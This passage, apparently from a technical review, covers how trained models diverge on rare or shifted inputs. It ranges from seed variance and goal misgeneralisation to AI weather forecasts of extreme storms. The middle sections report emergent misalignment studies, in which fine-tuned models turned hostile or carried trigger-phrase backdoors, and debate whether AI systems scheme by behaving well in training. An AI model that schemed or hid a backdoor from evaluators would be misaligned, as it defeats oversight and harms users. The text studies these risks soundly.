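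For photographs, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet dataset. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that others had pretrained on about 300 million images. The stress tests used corrupted versions of the test photographs and ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across models in brackets.

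| Test | 50 ResNet-50 models | 30 BiT models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9 (0.11) | 86.2 (0.09) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The spread on pixelated images is about 20 times the spread on the ordinary test. Chance cannot explain it, since independent errors on 50,000 photographs would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. On ObjectNet the spread is much smaller, although two ResNet-50 models gave different answers for 51 per cent of the images, compared with 16 per cent on the ordinary test. Part of that increase comes from lower accuracy, because two models that both misclassify an image can give different wrong answers.

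Medical evidence supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease, which differed only in their random initialisation at fine-tuning, varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. Some extra variation was likely because the new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test that allowed for the difference in size still gave a p-value of 0.007. Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities on all four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth.

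Another medical model predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records. Fifteen versions, with five random seeds for each of three network designs, scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a standard measure of detection. D'Amour and colleagues then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not needed for the diagnosis. The scores fell and varied more between versions. When two models differed only in the seed, the changes mostly reversed their decisions for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day did equally well on the ordinary test, which suggests that the models did not need to rely on it.

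These experiments probably understate the problem, because changing the seed explores only a small part of the near-optimal set. Developers also make arbitrary choices about the optimiser, the batch size and the format of the data. In the language experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, scores on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated, so passing one test is weak evidence of passing another. A developer therefore has to know which behaviours matter and test each of them.

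### A hundred runs of BERT

A well-known example of underspecification involves BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which the model has to decide whether the first implies the second. All the runs started from the same pretrained parameters and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

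On ordinary test pairs, each of the 100 runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. Two runs agreed on 93.1 per cent of the labels on average, and all the runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs. McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a set of pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence also occur in the first. This usually works on MNLI, but it fails when the subject and object change places. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these swapped pairs ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

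Both rules fit the training data almost equally well because it contains few pairs on which they give different answers. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found the runs using syntax and the runs using the word-overlap shortcut in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Once training enters one basin, further small steps are unlikely to move it to the other.

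McCoy and colleagues varied only the fine-tuning, but D'Amour and colleagues also repeated the pretraining of a larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. The ordinary scores again stayed within a point of each other, and they barely predicted the HANS score (a rank correlation of 0.07). The seed used in pretraining also mattered. When the task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, the models' accuracy ranged only from 96.0 to 96.5 per cent, but the correlation between their answers and the share of women in each occupation, a sign of reliance on stereotypes, ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a similar range, 0.31 to 0.55, across entirely different types of model.

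### Whether scale and pretraining have narrowed the spread

These experiments date from 2019 and 2020, and the models were small by current standards. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) tests models with up to 32 billion parameters, about 300 times as many as the BERT that McCoy and colleagues used. After fine-tuning on SNLI, a dataset similar to MNLI, OPT 30B scored 96.1 ± 0.1 per cent on SNLI's own test and 58.8 ± 5.6 on HANS. The newer OLMo2 32B scored 98.0 ± 0.1 and 66.7 ± 2.7. It was more accurate and more consistent than OPT on HANS, but its score varied more on MNLI (84.1 ± 5.1) than on HANS, although MNLI ought to be the easier change.

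These figures come from only three runs per model, each trained on 128 examples, which constrain what the model learns less than MNLI's full training set would. The HANS scores are also averages over many kinds of sentence, so they aren't directly comparable with the range of 0 to 66 per cent for swapped pairs. The figures still show that a model of this size can have a very stable test score and an unstable score elsewhere.

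A larger model isn't necessarily more stable between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one. Some of this variation comes from the particular examples in the test set and would average out over a bigger one. With that part removed, the estimated standard deviations were 0.21 and 2.08 points, so the larger model varied about ten times as much.

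How much pretraining runs differ depends on what one measures. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 new language models with 14 to 410 million parameters and found that training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outliers. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters had relatively stable scores for predicting text but varied greatly in accuracy on many benchmarks. The runs still varied substantially when they all saw the data in the same order.

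*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) comes closest to addressing rare cases. It compares the probabilities that separately trained models gave to the next word or word fragment. The models diverged during training, and only the larger ones became more alike again late in training. The models converged faster and more reliably on frequent words than on infrequent ones. Scale therefore seems to reduce the differences between models, but least where the training data are sparse.

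Averaging over seeds can hide differences that matter for safety. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that scores can fall into two separate groups, with some models learning a skill and others failing to. An average accuracy of 50 per cent might then match no individual model's accuracy. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), changing the seed did not affect accuracy on familiar inputs, but accuracy on unfamiliar inputs differed by more than 90 per cent in the most extreme comparison. The order of the data and the initial weights had effects of similar size.

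Recent medical models differ widely in how much the seed matters. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) compares four pretrained networks for chest X-rays over three fine-tuning seeds. The standard deviation of a detection score that runs from 0 to 1 was at most 0.001 for two of them and 0.014 for the least stable. *MVC-Bench* (2026) reports how well medical models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, and the spread of this measure across three seeds was ten times as large for the least stable model as for the most stable. Neither result concerns rare cases specifically, but both mean that using a pretrained network does not guarantee stability across seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that if two seeds of the same model can differ significantly, a significant difference between single runs of two models may not mean that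 one method is better.

Direct evidence about the largest current models is lacking because training one dozens of times would be extremely expensive. The 32-billion-parameter runs repeated only the fine-tuning of a single pretrained model, so they leave out any variation from different pretraining seeds.

### When accuracy under shift tracks ordinary accuracy

A large body of results seems to contradict all this. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested many image models on ordinary data and on shifted versions, including new photographs collected in the same way, satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new cameras. For many of these shifts, a model's accuracy on the new data was almost a fixed function of its ordinary accuracy:

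$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy under shift})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy})+b.$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. The values of $a$ and $b$ depend on the shift. The relation held across different architectures, training methods and amounts of data. A developer facing such a shift can choose the model with the best ordinary score. Miller and colleagues found exceptions, including some artificial image corruptions and a set of tissue slides from different hospitals.

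The two sets of findings are compatible because they come from different groups of models. Miller's models ranged widely in ordinary accuracy, and the more accurate ones generally did better under shift. D'Amour's 50 networks all had nearly the same ordinary accuracy, so differences in ordinary accuracy could explain little of the variation in their accuracy under shift. The correlations between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images were statistically indistinguishable from zero. For ObjectNet, the correlations were 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT.

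Later work found cases where the relation reverses. Teney, Lin, Oh and Abbasnejad (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, trained deliberately varied models on the tissue slides and found that some with lower ordinary accuracy did better at a new hospital. They warn that choosing models by ordinary accuracy can discard the most robust ones. In *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (2024), Sanyal and colleagues show that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can produce the same reversal. A model that fits the noise scores better on the equally noisy test, but the features it uses to do so fail elsewhere.

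Boglioni and colleagues tested whether success under one distribution shift predicts success under another, after accounting for ordinary accuracy. They measured a model repeatedly during fine-tuning, predicted its score on each shifted test from its ordinary score, and subtracted that prediction from its actual score. If a model has learned a generally sound rule, these differences should rise and fall together across tests. Sometimes they did, but sometimes they moved in opposite directions, and the same pair of tests could be positively related in one model and negatively related in another. The OPT 30B model that scored 86.0 per cent on MNLI scored only 49.7 per cent, about chance, on a test of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning.

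Even when a straight line reliably relates accuracy on the original data to accuracy on shifted data, it is of limited help with cases that are rare in both, because accuracy is an average over all cases.

### Goals that fit the same training levels

In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Here too, different behaviours can earn the same reward throughout training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In the training levels the coin was always at the far end, so "reach the coin" and "go to the end" led to the same actions and the same score.

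For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random place in each level. The agents still jumped over the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In an ordinary failure, the agent would lose those skills in the new level and fall into a pit. When the researchers moved the coin in as little as 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents ran past it much less often.

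The reward function was correct in every level, and the agents scored as high in training as agents that had learned to seek the coin would have. The networks' preference for going to the end of the level is an inductive bias, perhaps because moving right is simpler to learn than recognising a small object wherever it appears. These results come from small networks in simple games, and "goal" here describes a pattern in the agents' behaviour, whether or not anything inside the networks represents a goal.

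### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. None of these examples concerned people, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions on unrelated subjects. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. A version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates as high as 50 per cent.

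At least two rules fit the fine-tuning data: writing insecure code when asked for code, and behaving harmfully in general. A control experiment suggests that the apparent intent behind the examples affected the outcome. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a lesson on computer security, training on the same kind of code did not make the model behave harmfully in general. In another experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a trigger phrase. The resulting model behaved harmfully with the phrase and normally without it, so an evaluation that left out the phrase would have missed the change.

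In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about sport. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. A team at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that internal features associated with villainous characters became more active in affected models, and that a few hundred harmless examples could reverse the change.

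In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues examined why models learn the broad rule. They could make a model learn the narrow rule, giving bad advice only in the subject of the training data, only by adding a penalty for changes in its behaviour elsewhere. The broad rule reached a lower loss for a parameter change of the same size, and it was less affected by random disturbances to the parameters. The model therefore has an inductive bias towards the broad rule, which pretraining probably created. It already has a compact way to represent harmful behaviour in general, and adjusting that takes a smaller change than learning an exception. Experts surveyed before the original result was published did not predict it.

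The seed can matter here too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five copies of each model on the same data and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. Under realistic settings, with words chosen partly at random, the scores varied substantially in some cases. Testing the safety of one fine-tuned copy therefore reveals less than it seems to about the next copy from the same procedure.

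### Whether training is likely to select a dangerous function

The "saferous" function described earlier is safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. It belongs to the near-optimal set whenever the condition held throughout training. Researchers disagree about how likely training is to produce such a function.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses an argument that AI systems are likely to scheme, which here means behaving well during training so that developers deploy them unaltered. A capable system that understands it is in training has a reason to do this if it has almost any long-term goal. Many different goals would therefore lead to good training scores, and only a few of them are goals the developers want. Carlsmith considered the argument suggestive and put the probability of such scheming at about 25 per cent, assuming developers use current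 methods to train systems sophisticated enough for it.

Belrose and Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Among the functions that fit a training set, those that fail on the test set vastly outnumber those that succeed, yet trained networks usually succeed. Mingard and colleagues found, with networks on yes-or-no inputs, that a preference for simple functions can outweigh the greater number of complicated ones. A defender of the counting argument can accept this and count parameter settings instead of functions. The disagreement is then about whether a scheming system is simple for a network to represent, which nobody has measured. The experiments on narrow fine-tuning are relevant because a broadly harmful rule turned out to be the easier one. But the training data in those experiments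 were harmful, and the results don't show that ordinary data would produce such a rule.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, also count, and reach a reassuring conclusion for a system that nobody has yet built in full. Their predictor would answer questions with probabilities and would have no goals of its own. To get there, they propose three departures from current practice:

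- The training data would separate facts from claims. A text that asserts something would enter as "this author wrote this", so the predictor has to explain why people say things and is not trained to talk as they do.
- Training would aim at the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each statement given a prior and the data. It would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world, a requirement that they call consequence-invariance.
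- Before releasing an answer, a guardrail would ask the predictor how likely the answer is to cause harm, and would withhold it if the estimate is too high.

A predictor counts as dangerous if it would probably cause a specified harm despite the guardrail. To do so it would have to underestimate the danger in many related queries in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by their training loss, and let $R_{\text{shell}}$ be the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training. The factor $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most by which training can increase that share within a group. Then, at every step of training,

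$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous})\ \le\ C_{\text{bad}}\cdot R_{\text{shell}}.$$

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times as common, then at most one in a million trained predictors is dangerous. This inequality follows almost directly from how its two factors are defined, so its usefulness depends on the reasons for thinking that both are small.

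For $R_{\text{shell}}$, the reason is that coordination is unlikely to arise by chance. Suppose a plan succeeds only if the predictor misjudges ten safety queries, and an untrained predictor misjudges each one independently with a probability of 1 per cent. The chance of all ten errors is then $10^{-20}$. But this figure depends heavily on the errors being independent. If a single internal feature lowered all the harm estimates together, ten errors would be about as likely as one. In the models with emergent misalignment, a very small change to the parameters altered answers on many unrelated subjects. Those models had gone through the kind of training that Bengio and colleagues want to avoid, so they are not a counterexample to the theorem, but they show that coordinated behaviour does not always require many separate coincidences.

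For $C_{\text{bad}}$, the reason is consequence-invariance. If training never rewards the effects of a prediction, it doesn't directly search for dangerous predictors, and their share could increase only through an accidental link with something that training does reward. Bengio and colleagues argue that such links are weak, but their main theorem assumes a limit on them. They also require a prior and a dataset that nobody has engineered to favour harmful outcomes, and a method for separating facts from claims, which they specify only as a list of requirements. They accept that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, and rely on the coordination argument to cover this case.

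The theorem compares the predictor with the Bayesian posterior. It does not establish whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to indicate a hazard, and this further restriction matters most for rare cases. The theorem's scope explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to missing data. A driving system whose training data include no pedestrians in thick fog could give exactly the probability that its prior and data support, have no hidden goal, and still fail to brake.

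## Experiments on events and phrases missing from training

A model may fail on a rare event because its training data lacked such events or because the event is hard to predict. To find out which, researchers can choose a kind of event that the data contain, train some models with it and others without it, and test both groups on the same new examples. This takes a lot of computation, because every change to the data means training from scratch. Weather forecasting has produced some of the clearest results, since forecasts can be checked within days and compared with those from physics-based models, which calculate the weather from equations.

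### FourCastNet without strong cyclones

FourCastNet is a neural network that takes the state of the global atmosphere, described by 20 variables on a grid, and predicts the state six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input gives a forecast for several days. The network contains no physics equations and learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

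In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI weather model could forecast tropical cyclones stronger than any in its training data. They call such a storm a gray swan, meaning a physically possible event so rare that it is absent from the training data. Ordinary sea-level air pressure is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa), and the pressure at a cyclone's centre falls as the storm strengthens. In the ERA5 weather dataset, a central pressure below 988 hPa roughly corresponds to Category 3 or higher, and one below 970 hPa to Category 5, the strongest.

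The researchers made five training sets from data for 1979 to 2015. A snapshot here is the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment.

| Training set | Snapshots removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | None | Fairly accurate, somewhat too weak |
| Control | A random quarter, none with a strong tropical storm | About the same as with complete data |
| No strong storms | All with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, a quarter of the data | Much too weak |
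| No strong storms in the Western Pacific | About half of that quarter | Weaker than with complete data, but below 970 hPa for many storms |
| No strong storms in the North Atlantic | About 9 per cent of that quarter | Weaker than with complete data, but below 970 hPa for many storms |

The researchers trained five networks with different random starting parameters on each of the five sets, and each network took about a week on four processors. Removing the strong storms also removes a quarter of the data, so a network might do worse merely because it had less to learn from. The experiment therefore needs a control set that is equally small and has the same mix of seasons but keeps every strong storm.

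The test used 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Small errors in the starting state of a weather forecast grow quickly, so the researchers ran every network from 51 slightly different starting states. The five networks for each training set therefore gave 255 forecasts per storm.

In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour within 24 hours. The networks whose training data included strong storms predicted this about a day late, but the pressure fell below 970 hPa in almost all of their forecasts. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and then strengthened very slowly, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. That pressure corresponds to a moderate Category 3 storm, but Lee reached Category 5.

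The other storms gave similar results. When a forecast started a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, the networks trained without strong storms had some skill on the first day. The strengthening then slowed sharply near 988 hPa, the lowest tropical pressure in their training data, and the forecasts barely went below 980 hPa. When a forecast started a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, the networks predicted that it would weaken back towards pressures in their training data. None of their forecasts reached the lowest pressure that occurred. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable. This behaviour is more like the method in the earlier braking example that copies the nearest measurement than the network that continues in a straight line.

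The usual scores would not have warned a developer. The networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones, and even the paths of the Category 5 storms. A storm's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds around it, which are not rare. Someone who used the spread of the forecasts to measure uncertainty would also have been falsely reassured, because all 255 forecasts for Lee greatly underestimated its strength.

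Perhaps these networks had failed to learn the physics of cyclones. Sun and colleagues checked this with a balance of forces that real cyclones approximately obey above the lowest layer of air:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV .$$

Here $V$ is the wind speed around the centre, $r$ is the distance from the centre, $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $g$ is gravitational acceleration, and $f$ represents the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward pull of the low pressure, and the right side combines the centrifugal and Coriolis forces. For a wind of 50 metres per second, 50 kilometres from the centre and 20 degrees from the equator, the pressure surface must slope down towards the centre by about 5 metres per kilometre.

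The storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance, but the forecasts did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The networks trained on complete data came no closer to the balance than those trained without strong storms, although they predicted the storms' strength much better. Including strong storms in the training data therefore improved the forecasts without causing the networks to learn the balance, and a lack of balance cannot explain why the networks trained without strong storms failed.

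The researchers chose FourCastNet, an older model, because it was publicly available and took little compute to train. They expect newer models to share the limitation, since most learn in the same way, but they had tested only one model and one kind of extreme. If they are right, the problem also affects learned climate models, which can simulate thousands of years with little compute. Even a very long simulation would add little information about storms stronger than those in the few decades of training data.

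### Strong storms in another ocean

The networks trained without strong storms from one ocean basin did much better in that basin than the networks trained without any strong storms. They predicted strengthening for every test storm there, from both kinds of starting point. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms did about as well as those trained on complete data.

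This surprised the researchers because the inputs implicitly include location, so a network could have learned that cyclones in the Western Pacific never strengthen past 988 hPa. That rule fits the training data perfectly, but the data also fit the rule that cyclones strengthen in the same way in both oceans. The networks' inductive bias led them at least partway towards the second rule.

Sun and colleagues explain the result by dynamical similarity. The same physical processes drive tropical cyclones in both basins, so pressure, wind and the other variables change together in much the same way. The training set without strong tropical storms still had plenty of snapshots with pressures below 988 hPa, because mid-latitude storms often reach such values, but these did not enable the networks to forecast strong tropical storms. Mid-latitude storms draw their energy from the contrast between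 warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw it from the heat released when water vapour condenses. In the tropics, winds get much stronger as the pressure falls below 1,000 hPa, whereas in the middle latitudes low pressure often comes with weak winds.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not vary similarity alone. The Western Pacific cut left roughly half of the snapshots with strong tropical storms, and the North Atlantic cut left about nine-tenths. The networks that failed were trained on no such snapshots. The comparison therefore shows that strong tropical storms elsewhere help, but not how similar they have to be.

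### Dubai's rainfall in April 2024

A storm flooded Dubai in April 2024. In the ERA5 reanalysis, 60 millimetres of rain fell within 12 hours, averaged over a square of 100 by 100 kilometres around the city. The highest figure for that area between 1979 and 2020 was 33 millimetres. Two AI models, GraphCast from Google DeepMind and AIFS from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), still forecast a peak of over 50 millimetres five days ahead. This appears to contradict the result for cyclones.

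Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, considered two explanations. The models might have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, or they might have relied on translocation, meaning that they learned from equally strong storms in other regions. The researchers call an event a regional gray swan if it is unprecedented in its own region but has equally strong, dynamically similar precedents elsewhere, and a global gray swan if it has no such precedents anywhere.

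Dubai's storm was a regional gray swan. It was a middle-latitude storm that carried moist air north, and the training data contain many such storms with as much rain or more, up to 126 millimetres in 12 hours. The wind speed and humidity were each within the range recorded near Dubai, but their combination, which produced an unusually large flow of moisture from the south, had no local precedent.

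To test which explanation was right, the researchers changed GraphCast's training data. They capped 12-hour rainfall at 30 millimetres in every dynamically similar storm outside the Dubai area, left the Dubai data unchanged, and fine-tuned the model on the result. If GraphCast had extrapolated from local storms, its rainfall forecast for Dubai should have stayed the same. Instead, it fell to slightly above 30 millimetres. The fine-tuned model still predicted the storm's winds and pressures correctly, and its average accuracy over 72 other dates in 2024 hardly changed.

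This is good evidence that the forecast depended on storms in other places, but weaker evidence about what a model does when those storms are missing, because the researchers altered the heavy storms instead of removing them. The fine-tuned model was trained on storms that should have produced 80 or 100 millimetres of rain but were paired with 30, which taught it a false upper limit. A model trained without such storms would have had no examples for or against that limit. Settling this would require training GraphCast from scratch on data without the heavy storms, which the researchers considered too expensive.

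GraphCast's design may help it apply what it learns in one region to others. It uses the same learned parameters everywhere on the globe, much as a convolutional network uses the same pattern detector across an image. This builds in the assumption that weather follows the same rules everywhere, although the model also receives location data and can learn exceptions.

Training on comparable storms did not guarantee a good forecast. The five heaviest rainfalls from storms of this type between 2020 and 2023 reached 90 to 100 millimetres, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts reached only 30 to 60 millimetres. None of these events was a global gray swan, because the training data include a stronger one.

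Part of the shortfall comes from smoothing. Suppose that 100 millimetres of rain will fall in one of two neighbouring places, with equal probability. A forecast of 100 in one place and none in the other has an expected squared error of 10,000, because half the time it is right and half the time it is wrong by 100 in both places. A forecast of 50 in both places always has a squared error of 5,000. Training on squared error therefore favours a blurred forecast with no extreme rain. The effect appears in a third model, FuXi, whose forecast for Dubai peaked at about 25 millimetres five days ahead, but at 44 one day ahead, when the location was less uncertain. Since the same model with the same training data exceeded the local record one day ahead, a lack of examples can't fully explain its weaker five-day forecast.

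### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Case studies such as Dubai may not be representative. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) examined every local record in two test years. They divided the land surface, excluding Antarctica, into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2017, and counted any later value beyond these limits as a record.

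There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. Each record is for one place at one time, so one heatwave can account for thousands of them, and there are far fewer independent events than records. Heat records make up only about one in 1,100 of the combinations of place and time tested, so they have little effect on a model's average score.

The researchers compared GraphCast, FuXi and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. Over all the data, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES for most forecast lengths, and all three AI models were better on wind. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every forecast length, and its advantage was largest for the shortest forecasts. The results for 2018 were similar.

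The AI models consistently underestimated heat during heat records, cold during cold records and wind during wind records. Their errors also grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the old record, as if each forecast had a soft limit near the local maximum. HRES had no such trend for cold records, and only a mild tendency to underestimate heat and wind.

Part of this pattern could come from the choice of test cases. A forecast close to the average will understate any extreme outcome, so a test that includes only extreme outcomes favours models that predict extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by also selecting cases in which the forecast exceeded the record, whether or not the record was then broken. HRES still did better than the version of GraphCast adapted for daily use, though there were far fewer such cases. HRES also distinguished more accurately between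 occasions when a record was broken and those when it was not.

The three AI models tended to predict or miss records in the same places and at the same times. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models make errors on the same events, perhaps because they learned from the same data. The correlation alone does not prove that they share errors, since models that are often right would also agree with one another, but all three did underestimate the records. If models have a common gap in their training data, a forecaster should not treat their agreement as independent confirmation from each one.

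This study removed nothing from any training set, so it cannot show that missing data caused the errors. It also did not check whether each local record had a strong, similar precedent elsewhere, as Dubai's rainfall did. If many records had one, transfer between regions is much less reliable than the Dubai case suggests. Physics-based models have an advantage because their equations do not depend on whether a given temperature has occurred before. Those equations are a strong inductive bias with good independent support.

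### Better forecasts from newer models

The AI models in that comparison each produce a single forecast, which tends towards an average. Newer models generate many different forecasts, each of which can contain a sharp extreme. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) evaluated three of these newer models on 178 tropical cyclones and compared their forecasts with ECMWF's, which come from running its physical model many times from slightly different starting states.

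The AI models were better than the physics-based forecasts at predicting where the storms would go. For each storm, the researchers measured how much probability a set of forecasts gave to the positions where the storm was later observed. FGN, a Google DeepMind model, did better than the physics-based forecasts for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that qualified for this test. In the test years 2021 to 2023, two other AI models did better than the physics-based forecasts for 68 and 58 per cent of 106 storms. FGN also placed the strongest winds within the 2025 storms more accurately.

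FGN's peak winds were still too weak, and the range of its forecasts was often too narrow. But its wind and pressure varied together almost as they do in the reference data, with a rank correlation of −0.83 compared with −0.88. A correlation of −1 would mean that stronger wind always comes with lower pressure. Chalumeau and colleagues therefore argue that storms with weak winds do not prove that a model has failed to represent cyclones in general. The correlation is a looser test than the balance of forces, since a model can pass it with winds that are wrong at every pressure.

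Weak winds may also come from the training data. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, partly because its grid cells are about 28 kilometres wide, so a model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would underestimate them too. The 2025 versions were trained further on more accurate ECMWF data with stronger winds, but their storms stayed closer in strength to those in ERA5.

Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, reduced this problem with a model called WeatherNext Cyclones. They trained it on global weather data and a record of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, including their positions, sizes and maximum winds. The cyclone record is about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes for the weather data. In 2023 and 2024, the model's average error in predicting a storm's position five days ahead was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 kilometres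 for ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. Its three-day forecasts of maximum wind were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised American hurricane model, a gain about as large as physics-based models had made in a decade.

Alet and colleagues write that these results challenge the view that machine learning does poorly on extreme events. The results do challenge it for extreme events in general, and the older models' weak winds are no longer a reason to dismiss AI forecasts of cyclones. But neither study tested events stronger than any in the training data. Chalumeau and colleagues included every storm that reached hurricane strength (Category 1 or higher). WeatherNext Cyclones improved after its developers supplied thousands of relevant examples, as one would expect if FourCastNet failed because its training data lacked strong storms. Nobody has yet repeated the removal experiment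 with these newer models, so they might cope better with missing cases.

The errors of WeatherNext Cyclones were no more correlated with those of the physics-based models than those models' errors were with one another, and were often less correlated. The US National Hurricane Center averages the forecasts of several models. Alet and colleagues combined these averages with WeatherNext Cyclones, using weights tuned on cyclones from 2022. On later storms, the combination had an average error about 28 per cent smaller for position and about 6 per cent smaller for maximum wind than the centre's averages alone. The physics-based models still contributed useful information about wind.

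### Generating storms beyond the training record

One study does report success beyond the strongest storms in its training data. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) present StormGen, which uses a storm's first hours of rain to generate many possible continuations. They trained it on hourly rainfall maps of southeast Texas. For the main test, they set a cutoff for extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall and left all 96 storm windows beyond it out of training, including Hurricane Harvey of 2017. They then generated 32 continuations for each excluded storm. For a typical excluded storm, 34.4 per cent of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and the true peak.

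StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet in one respect, because the researchers gave it a description of an extreme type of storm, derived from the training data, along with the opening rainfall. It only had to produce a storm that fitted the description, whereas FourCastNet had to predict from the state of the atmosphere that a storm would become extreme. The boundary for removing storms was also based on combinations of duration and peak rainfall, so a removed storm could have an unusual combination without exceeding the training data in both.

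StormGen tends to generate storms that are too long and too wet, and this bias alone would push some of them past the boundary. Given a single hour of Harvey's rain, it generated 64 continuations for two watersheds in Houston. Their median rainfall over the next 24 hours was 268 millimetres, 60 per cent above the 168 millimetres in the reference data, though the reference value was within the range of the continuations. Overestimating rainfall may be less dangerous than missing a hurricane, but the result shows that a model can generate extreme values without predicting them well.

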